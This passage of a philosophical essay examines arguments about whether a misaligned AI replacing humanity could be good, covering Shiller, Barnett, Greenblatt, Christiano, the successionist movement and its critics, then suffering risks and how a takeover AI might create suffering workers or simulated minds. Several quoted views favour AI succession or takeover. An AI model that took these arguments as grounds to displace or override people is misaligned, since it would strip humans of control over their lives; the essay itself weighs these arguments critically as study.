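He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave our vices out of AI successors. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and it left us with bodies that decay, desires we can't fulfil and a tendency to be cruel to outsiders. For more on how badly human lives go, he refers readers to Benatar, who thinks humanity should die out without being replaced.

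Shiller's argument then relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. He argues for this from a principle most people already accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when doing so harms the future far more than it benefits us. Suppose we keep heating the planet. Different people will meet and have children, so the inhabitants of the hotter world would never have existed if we had stopped. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that we made them worse off, yet most of us still think it would be wrong to carry on. Our duty must therefore concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller finds it hard to see why such a duty would forbid us to choose a worse future but leave us free to pass up a better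 one. He adds that most policies do both good and harm in the far future, and a morality that counted only the harm would forbid nearly all of them.

Suppose the same land and energy could support either 10 people with a welfare of 5 each or 100 artificial creatures with a welfare of 9 each. Replacement raises total welfare from 50 to 900 and average welfare from 5 to 9, so it looks better by either measure, and Shiller doesn't have to choose between them.

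He proposes a gentle replacement in which each generation has fewer children until the last people grow old in the company of their artificial progeny. He rules out force and suicide, and anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. He claims that making way would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but not that refusing would be wrong.

Shiller agrees that struggle and imperfection might make our lives better, but designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections did them the most good. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we already had the right ones, and nobody feels lucky, for example, to be susceptible to cancer. He also expects creating artificial creatures to be easier than improving human beings, whose bodies nobody designed for repair, and improved humans would still need a lot of food and space.

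Shiller's argument from diversity is weaker. He says artificial creatures might vary more than people do, but that is a reason to add them to the world, not to replace humanity with them. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* would love to see an engineered forest with easily climbed trees, peaches and no mosquitoes, but not in place of every other forest. Shiller comes close to accepting this objection when he allows that a token number of people might live on in small communities, in which case humanity wouldn't go extinct.

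The weakest point is the claim that we would lose little by being replaced. Many people care about having children, and about belonging to a human community that will outlast them, more than almost anything else. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives gain meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide this "collective afterlife". If so, the last people might lose less than we imagine. But this is a reason to create artificial offspring, which we could do without replacing humans.

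Even if every step of Shiller's argument succeeds, it doesn't support accepting a misaligned AI. The argument depends on designers being able to determine what their creations will be like, and the makers of a misaligned AI have failed to do this. People who could reliably build a kind, wise and contented machine would have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

### Barnett's case without a designer

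The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that, for a utilitarian, unaligned AIs might be about as valuable as aligned ones, even if nobody had designed them to flourish. Utilitarians are impartial about whose preferences get satisfied. Unaligned AIs would have preferences and act to satisfy them, so aligning them with humans would change whose preferences get satisfied without obviously increasing total satisfaction.

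Alignment would still matter to a utilitarian if it made future beings more likely to be conscious. Barnett doubts that it would, because octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately (their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm), and most theories of consciousness appeal to how a mind processes information rather than to anything specific to biology. Aligned and unaligned AIs would also learn from much the same human data. He adds that an AI with a silly goal could still have a good life, since people take real satisfaction in luxury watches and a machine might take as much in paperclips.

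Alternatively, aligned AIs might be more likely to fill the universe with happy minds, because some humans want that. Barnett replies that very few do. He argues that people usually create conscious creatures to use them, as they do on farms, and that most people would rather preserve a wild habitat than cover it with data centres full of contented AIs. He expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own comfort. Whether the machines serving them were conscious would then depend on what cost least, as it would in an economy run by AIs.

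Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work has uncertain and perhaps roughly neutral value. He still thinks an AI that killed everyone would do something terrible to the people alive at the time, and he supports alignment work for their sake. But he opposes long delays to AI because they would deprive the same people of wealth and medical progress.

Barnett's argument requires either that the AIs be conscious or that preferences count even when nobody feels anything. Someone who cares only about experience therefore has to assume the AIs would be conscious, while a preference utilitarian may not have to. For a pessimist, if H is worth −1 and M is "about as valuable", M is worth about −1 too. Barnett's conclusion therefore weakens the case for alignment but gives nobody a reason to welcome a takeover.

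### Value made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in the future to come from agents who set out to create it, and very little from by-products of the economy. As with Shulman's hedonium, a small group of altruists could matter more than everyone else combined. If most people competed for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

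To see how much this matters, suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. A unit spent on ordinary purposes produces 1 unit of value, and a unit spent on deliberately creating good lives produces 1,000. If humans spend 99 units on themselves and 1 on creating good lives, the result is

99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,099.

An AI civilisation might divide its resources in the same way but have a different idea of a good life. Greenblatt thinks that two agents both trying to maximise good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much value they produced, judged by either one's standards. The AI civilisation would then produce 99 + 10 = 109, about a tenth as much.

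Barnett objects that happiness counts just as much when an agent creates it for itself. Greenblatt accepts that a selfish AI's happiness would count, but thinks selfish agents would create far fewer minds than altruists. He also suspects that current training methods give AIs preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences.

They also disagree about how much of our morality an unaligned AI would inherit. In the same exchange Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered a toy model with a million possible values, of which humanity holds 1,000. Utilitarianism is certainly one of the 1,000, so if people divide their resources equally among their values, it gets a thousandth. An unaligned AI also holds 1,000 values, but picks them at random. It has only a one in a thousand chance of picking utilitarianism, and utilitarianism's expected share falls to

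1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Barnett would reject the random draw, because an AI trained on human writing would absorb human ideas about what matters. If that training gave it a 50% chance of picking up utilitarianism, the expected share for utilitarianism would be 1/2,000, half of what humans would give it. He also asks why Shah isn't equally worried about our grandchildren, given that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah answers that he has much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI. That seems likely, but we can't work out how much more from a model whose numbers are invented.

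The model is awkward for a pessimist because human values certainly include some cruelty as well as some compassion, and keeping human values preserves both. Greenblatt's reply favours H only for those who expect people trying to do good to have much more effect than people trying to do harm, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz did.

### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two easily confused questions: whether we can harm or benefit an AI, and whether it would be good for that AI to get what it wants. A contented paperclip maximiser might deserve our kindness and still be a terrible successor to humanity. People who trust AI successors often picture them as our children, but Christiano thought corporations were just as good a comparison. Our successors might resemble an automated soft-drinks company pursuing its own odd version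 of profit, rather than children making strange art in space.

Christiano thought an unaligned successor could be good, and described one way to look for one. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay written by a human with help from language models, explains his thought experiment. We simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. Then we test whether its members are "nice", in particular whether they would hand their world over to a civilisation they had simulated rather than risk extinction. If they pass, we give them control of our world. The test appeals to the golden rule, since we might be the simulated ones.

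The procedure is dangerous because the simulated people could pretend to be nice, and evolving them might involve a great deal of suffering. One reader also objected that a civilisation we would be glad to hand over to shares our values, so it is aligned after all. Christiano was using "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, and a good civilisation needn't obey anyone. But the reader was right that a civilisation's value has to come from what it cares about. Christiano thought an AI's goals were unlikely to produce much good by accident if we wouldn't be happy to see it achieve them.

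Even with a good unaligned successor available, he would rather build an aligned AI first and keep the successor as a fallback, because an aligned AI would leave us time to think before doing anything irreversible. Greenblatt similarly argues, against Barnett, that if humans would waste most of the future, we should willingly hand it to a successor built with great care, which we can do only if no other AI has already taken control of the future.

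### The people who want AI to inherit

AI successionists, who regard AI as our rightful heir, gathered in New York in September 2025 for an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, though attending did not mean they agreed with successionism. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

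That organiser was Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. He compares consciousness, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggests that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

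Others appeal to kinship between humans and AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), a critical essay on why such ideas catch on, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton says that we guide and teach our children without treating them as machines to control, and he expects AI to be no different.

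The economist Robin Hanson means the family relation literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs are our descendants rather than rival aliens living alongside us, and that natural selection doesn't favour creatures that side with their own generation against later ones. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he explains that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist, with or without DNA. A novelist's descendants include the novels and any writers they influence. Even a pebble knocked along by another pebble counts as a descendant, though it carries little forward. AIs already inherit a lot of our culture and could go on spreading it for a very long time.

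Hanson's readers reasonably asked why any of this should make us care about AIs. Selection may explain why parents indulge their children, but it doesn't follow that they ought to feel the same about whatever fits a broad definition of "descendant". Hanson's own criteria also count against a violent takeover. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are, among other things, those who least hurt our other descendants, and an AI that killed our human children would do very badly by that criterion.

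Successionism has reached some of the most powerful people in technology. According to Samuel's Vox article, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. In October 2026 Musk himself used the phrase "biological bootloader", which likens humanity to the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. The phrase could express pride or dread. The effective accelerationists, a movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, have faith that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems, and they want to speed up that process.

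Very little of this resembles the bleak view. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports that the writer David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics", and "cheerful" seems accurate. Faggella wants as much consciousness as possible because he expects it to be wonderful, while a pessimist fears a universe full of minds because many might suffer. Some successionists do disparage humanity. Faggella, for example, has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. But his complaint is about how little humans can achieve, and someone could share it while thinking that human lives are happy on the whole.

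### The critics

Samuel objects to talk of a more valuable species by asking, "But more valuable to whom?" She thinks things are valuable only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humanity serves a cosmic purpose. It is weaker against Shiller, because a conscious successor's life would be valuable to that successor, just as ours are to us. Samuel accepts that humans have always changed and will keep changing, and thinks humanism needs a better account of which changes to welcome.

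Kulveit offers an explanation of why people find successionism, the belief that AI ought to replace us, attractive, whether or not it is true. Many of those who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and nearly everyone wants to see themselves as the hero. Successionism removes this conflict because it lets the builders believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. The closer people are to the work, the more they need this kind of relief. A commenter replied that belief in AI safety could be explained in much the same way, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Kulveit accepts part of this and separately lists some direct objections. The most useful is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession, some day, might be good, and then behave as if they had shown that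 whatever succession we are likely to get would be good.

Torres (2026) objects to the word "successionism" in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, and criticises Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström, who also wrote about the movement in 2026, for giving the impression that only successionists want our species to disappear. Many people in Silicon Valley reject autonomous AI successors but hope to become "posthuman" themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres argues that biological humans would soon die out in a world run by such beings, because we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted.

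The distinction between heirs who replace us and heirs we turn into is useful, and the usual vocabulary hides it. The prediction is more doubtful. Torres counts people as pro-extinctionists partly because of where their plans would lead, and concedes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Someone can want to upload minds without wanting everyone else gone, even if Torres is right that uploading would lead to that.

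### Two successors

In a thought experiment, two civilisations of machines behave in exactly the same way. Both settle a million planets, do physics, write symphonies and talk fondly about their lives, but the machines in one are conscious and content while those in the other feel nothing.

A classical utilitarian would think the contented machines enormously valuable and the unconscious ones worthless. Most successionists who care about bliss ought to agree, and Faggella's flame would have gone out in the unconscious civilisation, however far that civilisation spread. Those who admire intelligence for its own sake have less reason to mind the absence of consciousness. A preference utilitarian has to decide whether an unconscious machine has preferences that count. Someone who values knowledge or beauty even when nobody experiences it could see some worth in the symphonies.

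Because strict negative utilitarians give bliss no weight, they would prefer the unconscious civilisation to the contented machines if those machines ever suffered at all. A strict pessimist would therefore consider an unconscious successor the safest, while a hopeful successionist would consider it a disaster. The two may welcome the same takeover, but only because they expect different outcomes.

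In practice nobody would get to choose from a labelled pair, and there is a third civilisation to consider, whose machines behave like the others but are miserable. Let H be worth −1. Suppose that an AI's successors have a 50% chance of feeling nothing, a 40% chance of being content, worth +5, and a 10% chance of being miserable, worth −30. The expected value of M is

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−30) = 0 + 2 − 3 = −1,

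exactly the same as H. Contented successors are four times as likely as miserable ones here, and M still does no better than a future the pessimist already thinks worse than nothing.

We couldn't find out whether AIs are conscious by asking them. Kulveit notes that companies often instruct their AIs to deny being conscious, while AI characters that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and resources from the people who talk to them. Both pressures affect what AIs say about themselves, whether or not they are conscious. Even Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created an artificial mind, and anyone unsure whether AI successors would have minds should be slow to let them replace humanity.

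### Whether a better civilisation would wrong the people it replaced

Even if we knew that the successors would be conscious and far happier than we are, an AI that killed us to make room for them would wrong us on almost any view that recognises rights. If someone throws a family out of its home and gives the house to a happier family, the second family's happiness does not compensate the first. Likewise, the people alive during a takeover would suffer all the harm and receive none of the benefit. They would have a complaint even if the AI spared their lives and took only their control over their own affairs.

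Barnett argues that everyone now alive will die of ageing and be replaced anyway, and that preferring human replacements to artificial ones looks like favouritism towards a species. This argument has some force against people who care about *Homo sapiens* in the abstract. But it doesn't address the objection that a takeover robs people of their lives or freedom, which would also apply if the usurpers were human. Wanting one's own children to have a future is also more than loyalty to a species.

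The childless ending that Shiller describes is much harder to object to. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last generation lived comfortably, it would be difficult to name anyone who had been wronged, since the children they didn't have would never exist. Kulveit suggests that we would betray all the generations who struggled to get us here, and that people now alive have no right to decide for everyone who might have lived. But our ancestors wanted many things that we don't owe them, and couples decide every day not to have children they could have had.

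The main obstacle to acceptable replacement is consent. Shiller wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children, so his version of replacement leads to extinction only if everyone agrees to forgo them. In a population of billions, some people will always want children, and humanity survives as long as even one community keeps raising them. Kulveit thinks most people want their children to inherit the future. If so, force or trickery would be the main ways to bring about replacement, and a misaligned AI might be good at both.

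## What a suffering risk is and how it compares with extinction

The danger that an AI might replace us with vast numbers of miserable machines is one example of a suffering risk, or s-risk. The term also covers some futures that most people would consider very good on balance, so an s-risk isn't necessarily worse than extinction.

### The empty column in Bostrom's chart

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they would affect and how badly. He used only two levels of intensity. People can recover from or cope with an "endurable" harm, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently ruins their prospects, so he put death and life imprisonment in the same class. He defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal.

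Bostrom drew a more detailed chart in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Severity ran from "imperceptible" (the loss of one hair) through "endurable" (a stolen car) to "crushing" (a fatal car crash), followed by a column that he labelled "hellish" in brackets and left empty. He acknowledged in a note that some states, such as horrible incurable diseases, may be much worse than death, but he chose not to explore the idea.

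The chart doesn't separate the outcomes that matter most to a pessimist. "Crushing" covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life, so an AI that left the universe empty would go in the same box as one that filled it with suffering minds. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made a similar complaint about Bostrom's definition of existential risk in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They proposed a separate category for suffering risks and credited Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term.

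*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives examples of hellish harms, from long torture followed by death for one person to a "global hellscape" for everyone. To show that something can be worse than death, it cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Those patients were mostly imagining conditions they hadn't experienced. People who choose euthanasia are better evidence, because they have experienced the condition they want to escape. But a civilisation is harder to judge than a patient, because it usually contains happy people as well as miserable ones.

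### Three kinds of outcome

Sotala and Gloor's definition requires severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history, so severity alone isn't enough. In the introductory talk *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man speeds up time for an uploaded human mind called Greta, who endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Her suffering may be hellish, but the scale is too small because she is only one victim. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) excludes even factory farming, on the grounds that an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than there is now.

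Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap:

- *Astronomical suffering*: at some time, a fraction of the population suffers so badly, and in such numbers, that it outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- *Net suffering*: at some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- *Pan-generational net suffering*: the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones when we count everyone who will ever live.

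Suppose a civilisation begins with 10 quadrillion miserable digital workers and 2 quadrillion contented owners, which is a net suffering outcome. If the owners then stop using such workers and another 90 quadrillion people live happily, the total is 92 quadrillion happy lives and 10 quadrillion miserable ones. The outcome is no longer one of pan-generational net suffering, even though the workers were never compensated.

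Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians might accept the first two kinds of outcome if they led to much more happiness later, but would want to avoid pan-generational net suffering under all circumstances. This follows from their simplified scoring, which counts every happy life as +1 and every unhappy one as −1, but it needn't follow if intensity matters. A world of 51 slightly unhappy people at −1 each and 49 ecstatic people at +10 each has a total of +439, so a classical utilitarian would welcome it. A world of 60 mildly happy people and 40 victims of torture isn't a net suffering outcome under their scoring, but almost anyone would think it dreadful.

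### Measuring suffering against the future

The Center on Long-Term Risk now defines s-risks by comparison with expected future suffering instead of past suffering. The current text of Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in 2019, says s-risks involve "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering we should expect in the future. The Center's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same definition and explains that only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control is relevant.

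An event can be an s-risk by one definition but not the other. Let all the suffering on Earth so far be 1 unit, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the future will contain a trillion units and a 99% chance that it will contain 10. The expected amount is then about 10 billion units. An event that caused a million units would be an s-risk by the 2017 definition, because it would far exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. It probably wouldn't be one by the later definition, because it would amount to only a ten-thousandth of the expected suffering.

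Someone who thought the trillion-unit future impossible would expect 10 units, and would call the same event an s-risk under either definition. The later definition suits an organisation that wants to find the largest sources of expected suffering, but it makes the term's meaning depend on a forecast. The 2017 definition is easier to use for comparing a human-led future with an AI-led one, because its standard is fixed.

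### A galaxy where 99.9% of minds flourish

Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. A galaxy with 100,000 such stars could then support 10^30. If 99.9% of those minds flourished and 0.1% lived in torment, the tormented minds would number 10^27, or roughly ten million billion for every human who has ever lived. This would be an astronomical suffering outcome but not a net suffering outcome, because flourishing minds would outnumber tormented ones by 999 to 1.

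Take a typical thousand of these minds. If a flourishing life is worth +1 and a tormented one −1, a classical utilitarian values them at 999 − 1 = +998. Torment may be much worse than flourishing is good, so suppose it is worth −100. The total is still 999 − 100 = +899. It becomes negative if we also give suffering ten times as much moral weight as happiness:

999 − 10 × 100 = −1.

A future can therefore be far better than an empty one despite containing an s-risk outcome, or worse than an empty one without containing any. Suppose humanity never left Earth, and everyone from now on had a life slightly worse than not existing. A classical utilitarian would prefer an empty future, even though the suffering would be neither severe nor astronomical in scale.

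On some moral views, every s-risk outcome is worse than an empty future. Strict negative utilitarians, antifrustrationists and people who think happiness is only the absence of suffering all hold that no amount of flourishing could make up for the 10^27 tormented minds. Lexical threshold theorists agree if the torment crosses their threshold of severity, and people who put a ceiling on the value of happiness agree if the suffering exceeds that ceiling. Even on these views, an outcome can be worse than an empty future without being an s-risk. A strict negative utilitarian, for example, prefers an empty future to one that contains a single pinprick.

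The work that introduced s-risks allowed for good futures that contain s-risk outcomes. Althaus and Gloor describe a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count the event that creates the unhappy beings as an s-risk but not as an existential risk. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) similarly says that an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering, while a thriving civilisation that used small programs able to suffer could be an s-risk outcome without losing its potential. Baumann places uncontrolled AI in both categories, but it belongs in both only if the AI creates suffering.

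Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, instead treat s-risks as a special class of existential risk. Daniel does too, but he concedes that a universe one-quarter full of suffering and three-quarters full of happiness may be an exception. Baumann points out that whether an s-risk is an existential risk depends on what we mean by humanity's "potential". If fulfilling that potential requires a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition.

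Someone could also think the 99.9% galaxy good on balance and still object to creating it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for somebody else's pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't relieve anything bad. He thinks we may drive a little less carefully to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. The galaxy's tormented minds never consented, and its flourishing minds receive a pure benefit, since they would have missed nothing if they had never existed.

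A critic could reply that this reasoning counts against letting humanity continue, since some future people will certainly suffer terribly. Knutsson might accept much of that, because he sees nothing bad in a lifeless planet staying lifeless. But his argument is about what we may do to people, and it doesn't show that the galaxy is worse than an empty one.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

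Baumann classifies s-risks by how they come about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something somebody wants. For example, a civilisation might run its economy on digital workers that learn through pain because that is the cheapest way to train them. In an agential s-risk, somebody wants the victims to suffer, as when a sadistic ruler uses new technology to torture more people than any past tyrant could. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. If animals were starving and being eaten alive on many planets, their suffering could be astronomical even if no intelligent being had ever visited them. If humans had put the animals there, the risk would be incidental.

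A misaligned AI could cause incidental or agential s-risks. Natural s-risks, like the suffering of wild animals on Earth, could continue without us. Baumann considers these the least worrying kind, since we have seen no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. Daniel thinks deliberate cruelty accounts for only a tiny part of the danger, which would make incidental s-risks and those that arise from conflict the main concern. Both judgements could easily be wrong. Baumann warns that his examples might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, because we may be unable to foresee the rest, just as medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb.

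### How likely s-risks are

Sotala and Gloor write that the probability of s-risks is comparable to that of extinction. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Neither source gives a number, and both could be right, because not every s-risk is among the worst.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that a civilisation from Earth settles the galaxy. If a fifth of the futures in which the galaxy is settled contained astronomical suffering, the probability of an s-risk outcome would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, the same as for extinction. If only one in fifty of those futures contained more suffering than happiness, the probability of such a future would be 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%. A pessimist who wants to know whether an AI's future would be worse than nothing needs the 1% figure rather than the 10% s-risk figure.

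One of Sotala and Gloor's arguments relies on what they call the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Many things have to go right for a complex project to succeed, and one failure can ruin it. So if competition pushes civilisation in more or less random directions, the changes will probably be bad for what humans value. This is a good reason to doubt that we will reach a utopia, but a weaker one to expect torment, because most failures might leave a world with little of value.

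Sotala and Gloor also consider evidence that people can be happier than their circumstances suggest. Slum dwellers in one study reported being more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might expect, including a mother who had lost two daughters but took joy in her surviving son. Sotala and Gloor caution that people can be satisfied with life and still have painful feelings. The study also concerns people who had families and some freedom, so we can learn little from it about minds built for work.

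Daniel argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since they require no technology that people who worry about AI don't already discuss. The main requirements are superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can suffer. But extinction by AI doesn't require the second. If an AI takeover had a 10% chance, and the AI's machines had an even chance of being able to suffer, the chance of a takeover leading to an s-risk involving those machines would be at most 5%. It would be lower if the AI might not make them suffer. Daniel's claim is easier to defend if we include s-risks that humans might cause.

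Althaus and Gloor add that s-risks could happen in many unrelated ways, and that people tend to underestimate how quickly small probabilities add up. Twenty independent scenarios with a 0.5% chance each give a 9.5% chance that at least one will happen. But if each has a 0.001% chance, the total is only 0.02%. A long list of scenarios is therefore alarming only if the individual probabilities aren't tiny, and we can't tell from the list whether they are.

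If we value extreme happiness and extreme suffering about equally, Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly by a large margin. They object to the confidence of some prominent effective altruists, who privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. The guide acknowledges some general reasons to think s-risks very improbable, including the lack of direct evidence for them and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point that few agents want suffering. The recent literature has no standard estimate of the probability of s-risks, and Grey and Segerie's 2025 chapter covers them only in a short optional note that gives no probability.

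There are many more estimates of extinction risk. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put existential risk at 10–20% for the century. In an informal poll, experts on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century.

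These figures cover different periods and different events, and existential risk already includes some s-risks. We can't combine Hubinger's 10% with Sotala and Gloor's word "comparable" to get 10% for s-risks, because Sotala and Gloor wrote nine years earlier and attached no figure to the word.

### Probabilities without a track record

Nobody can estimate the probability of an s-risk by counting past cases, because none has ever happened to our knowledge, and we have no sample of other civilisations to compare ourselves with. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires, and for an asteroid strike big enough to kill everyone, scientists can at least count smaller impacts. Factory farming is the nearest thing to a smaller version of an s-risk, but we can't work out from a single case how often a civilisation that settles space will repeat it. Estimates of extinction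 by AI have the same weakness, since it has never happened either.

The probabilities in this debate are degrees of belief. Bostrom compares them to the risk of entering a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The cave might be empty, but it is reasonable to stay out if you can't tell.

He also points out that a very low estimate has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some s-risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly flawed. If the chance of the s-risk in that case is one in a thousand, the flaw alone contributes

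0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls s-risks practically impossible. It doesn't tell us the right figure, though, because the one in a thousand is also a guess. The same correction would raise a tiny estimate of a wonderful future.

### How much a tiny probability should count

By expected value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^27 tormented minds in the galaxy is as bad as the certain torment of 10^15, which is far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill use the same arithmetic to argue for protecting humanity, but Bostrom notes that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories based on expected value.

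Daniel denies that the case for worrying about s-risks is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that we should follow religious commands however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell is so bad. He says Pascal had no good reason to think one hell more probable than a competing one, whereas s-risks are a plausible result of technologies that we have independent reasons to expect. This is a good reply if the probability of an s-risk is something like 1%, but it doesn't help anyone who concedes that the probability is minuscule and relies on the size of the harm.

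Another approach is to ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This keeps the most far-fetched scenario from determining the answer, but the answer then depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. A million separate scenarios with a one-in-a-billion chance each would all fall below the cutoff, even though the chance that one of them happens is about one in a thousand. Since s-risks could arise in many ways, it makes more sense to apply the cutoff to all of them together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that s-risks may be probable enough to count even for people who ignore tiny chances.

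If H and M carried equal tiny chances of the same vast suffering, those chances would cancel out in a choice between them. As in the break-even sum, the choice depends on how the two futures differ, and we can't work out that difference from a single overall probability of s-risks.

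## How an indifferent or hostile AI could cause vast suffering

To compare a misaligned AI's future, M, with a human-led one, H, we need to know how the suffering would come about. An AI that didn't care about suffering could cause it as a by-product of its work or research. Powerful AIs could cause it by threatening each other, and an AI that had come to like hurting others could cause it on purpose. These routes rest on different assumptions, some much easier to doubt than others.

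### Workers that feel pain

An AI that had taken over would need a labour force, which might be made up of robots or programs without bodies. Tomasik calls such workers "suffering subroutines" if they can suffer. Sotala and Gloor think an AI might build them because pain is useful. Pain makes an animal pull its paw out of a fire and not put it back, and since pain is what evolved, it may be the simplest way to get that behaviour. If it were also the most efficient way to stop a mining robot from wrecking its drill, an AI with no objection to pain would use it.

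This could cause vast suffering only if the workers can suffer, painful designs work at least as well as painless ones, and the AI doesn't care enough to choose a painless design anyway. Sotala and Gloor see little reason to expect it to care. Humans evolved empathy in groups whose members needed one another, but an AI without rivals wouldn't need anyone's goodwill.

Sotala and Gloor also explain why such workers might suffer without much joy to offset it. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts flight, whereas positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which help a person build skills, friendships and other resources. An AI running a command economy would want the specific responses but might have little use for workers with friends and possessions. This is very speculative, since it assumes that emotions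 would serve the same purposes in designed machines as in people. An AI might also want its workers to be curious, and Sotala and Gloor accept that it would value whatever skills the work required.

They describe three sorts of AI that might create such workers:

- *Indifference*: alignment has failed, and the AI puts no value on avoiding suffering.
- *Anthropocentrism*: the AI cares about humans, or about minds that are sufficiently like ours, and ignores all others.
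- *Uncooperativeness*: the AI follows something like classical utilitarianism and makes no concessions to people with other values.

The uncooperative AI would prefer its workers not to suffer, but it would be in a hurry. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in colonising space costs 10^14 potential lives. If redesigning the colonisation robots so that they felt no pain took one day, the delay would cost

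86,400 × 10^14 ≈ 8.6 × 10^18 lives.

An AI that took this estimate literally would send the suffering robots, unless their suffering outweighed the value of all those lives.

Only the indifferent AI results from failed alignment. People could build either of the others on purpose, so workers could suffer in H as well as in M.

### Simulated people and animals

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for harm an AI might do to conscious beings that exist only inside its own computations. To study human psychology, it might simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to find out how often intelligent species arise and whether it should expect to meet one. It would probably leave starvation and disease in these simulations, because removing them would make the results less accurate. The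 Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out that detailed simulations would help with complicated plans, so many kinds of civilisation would have a reason to run them.

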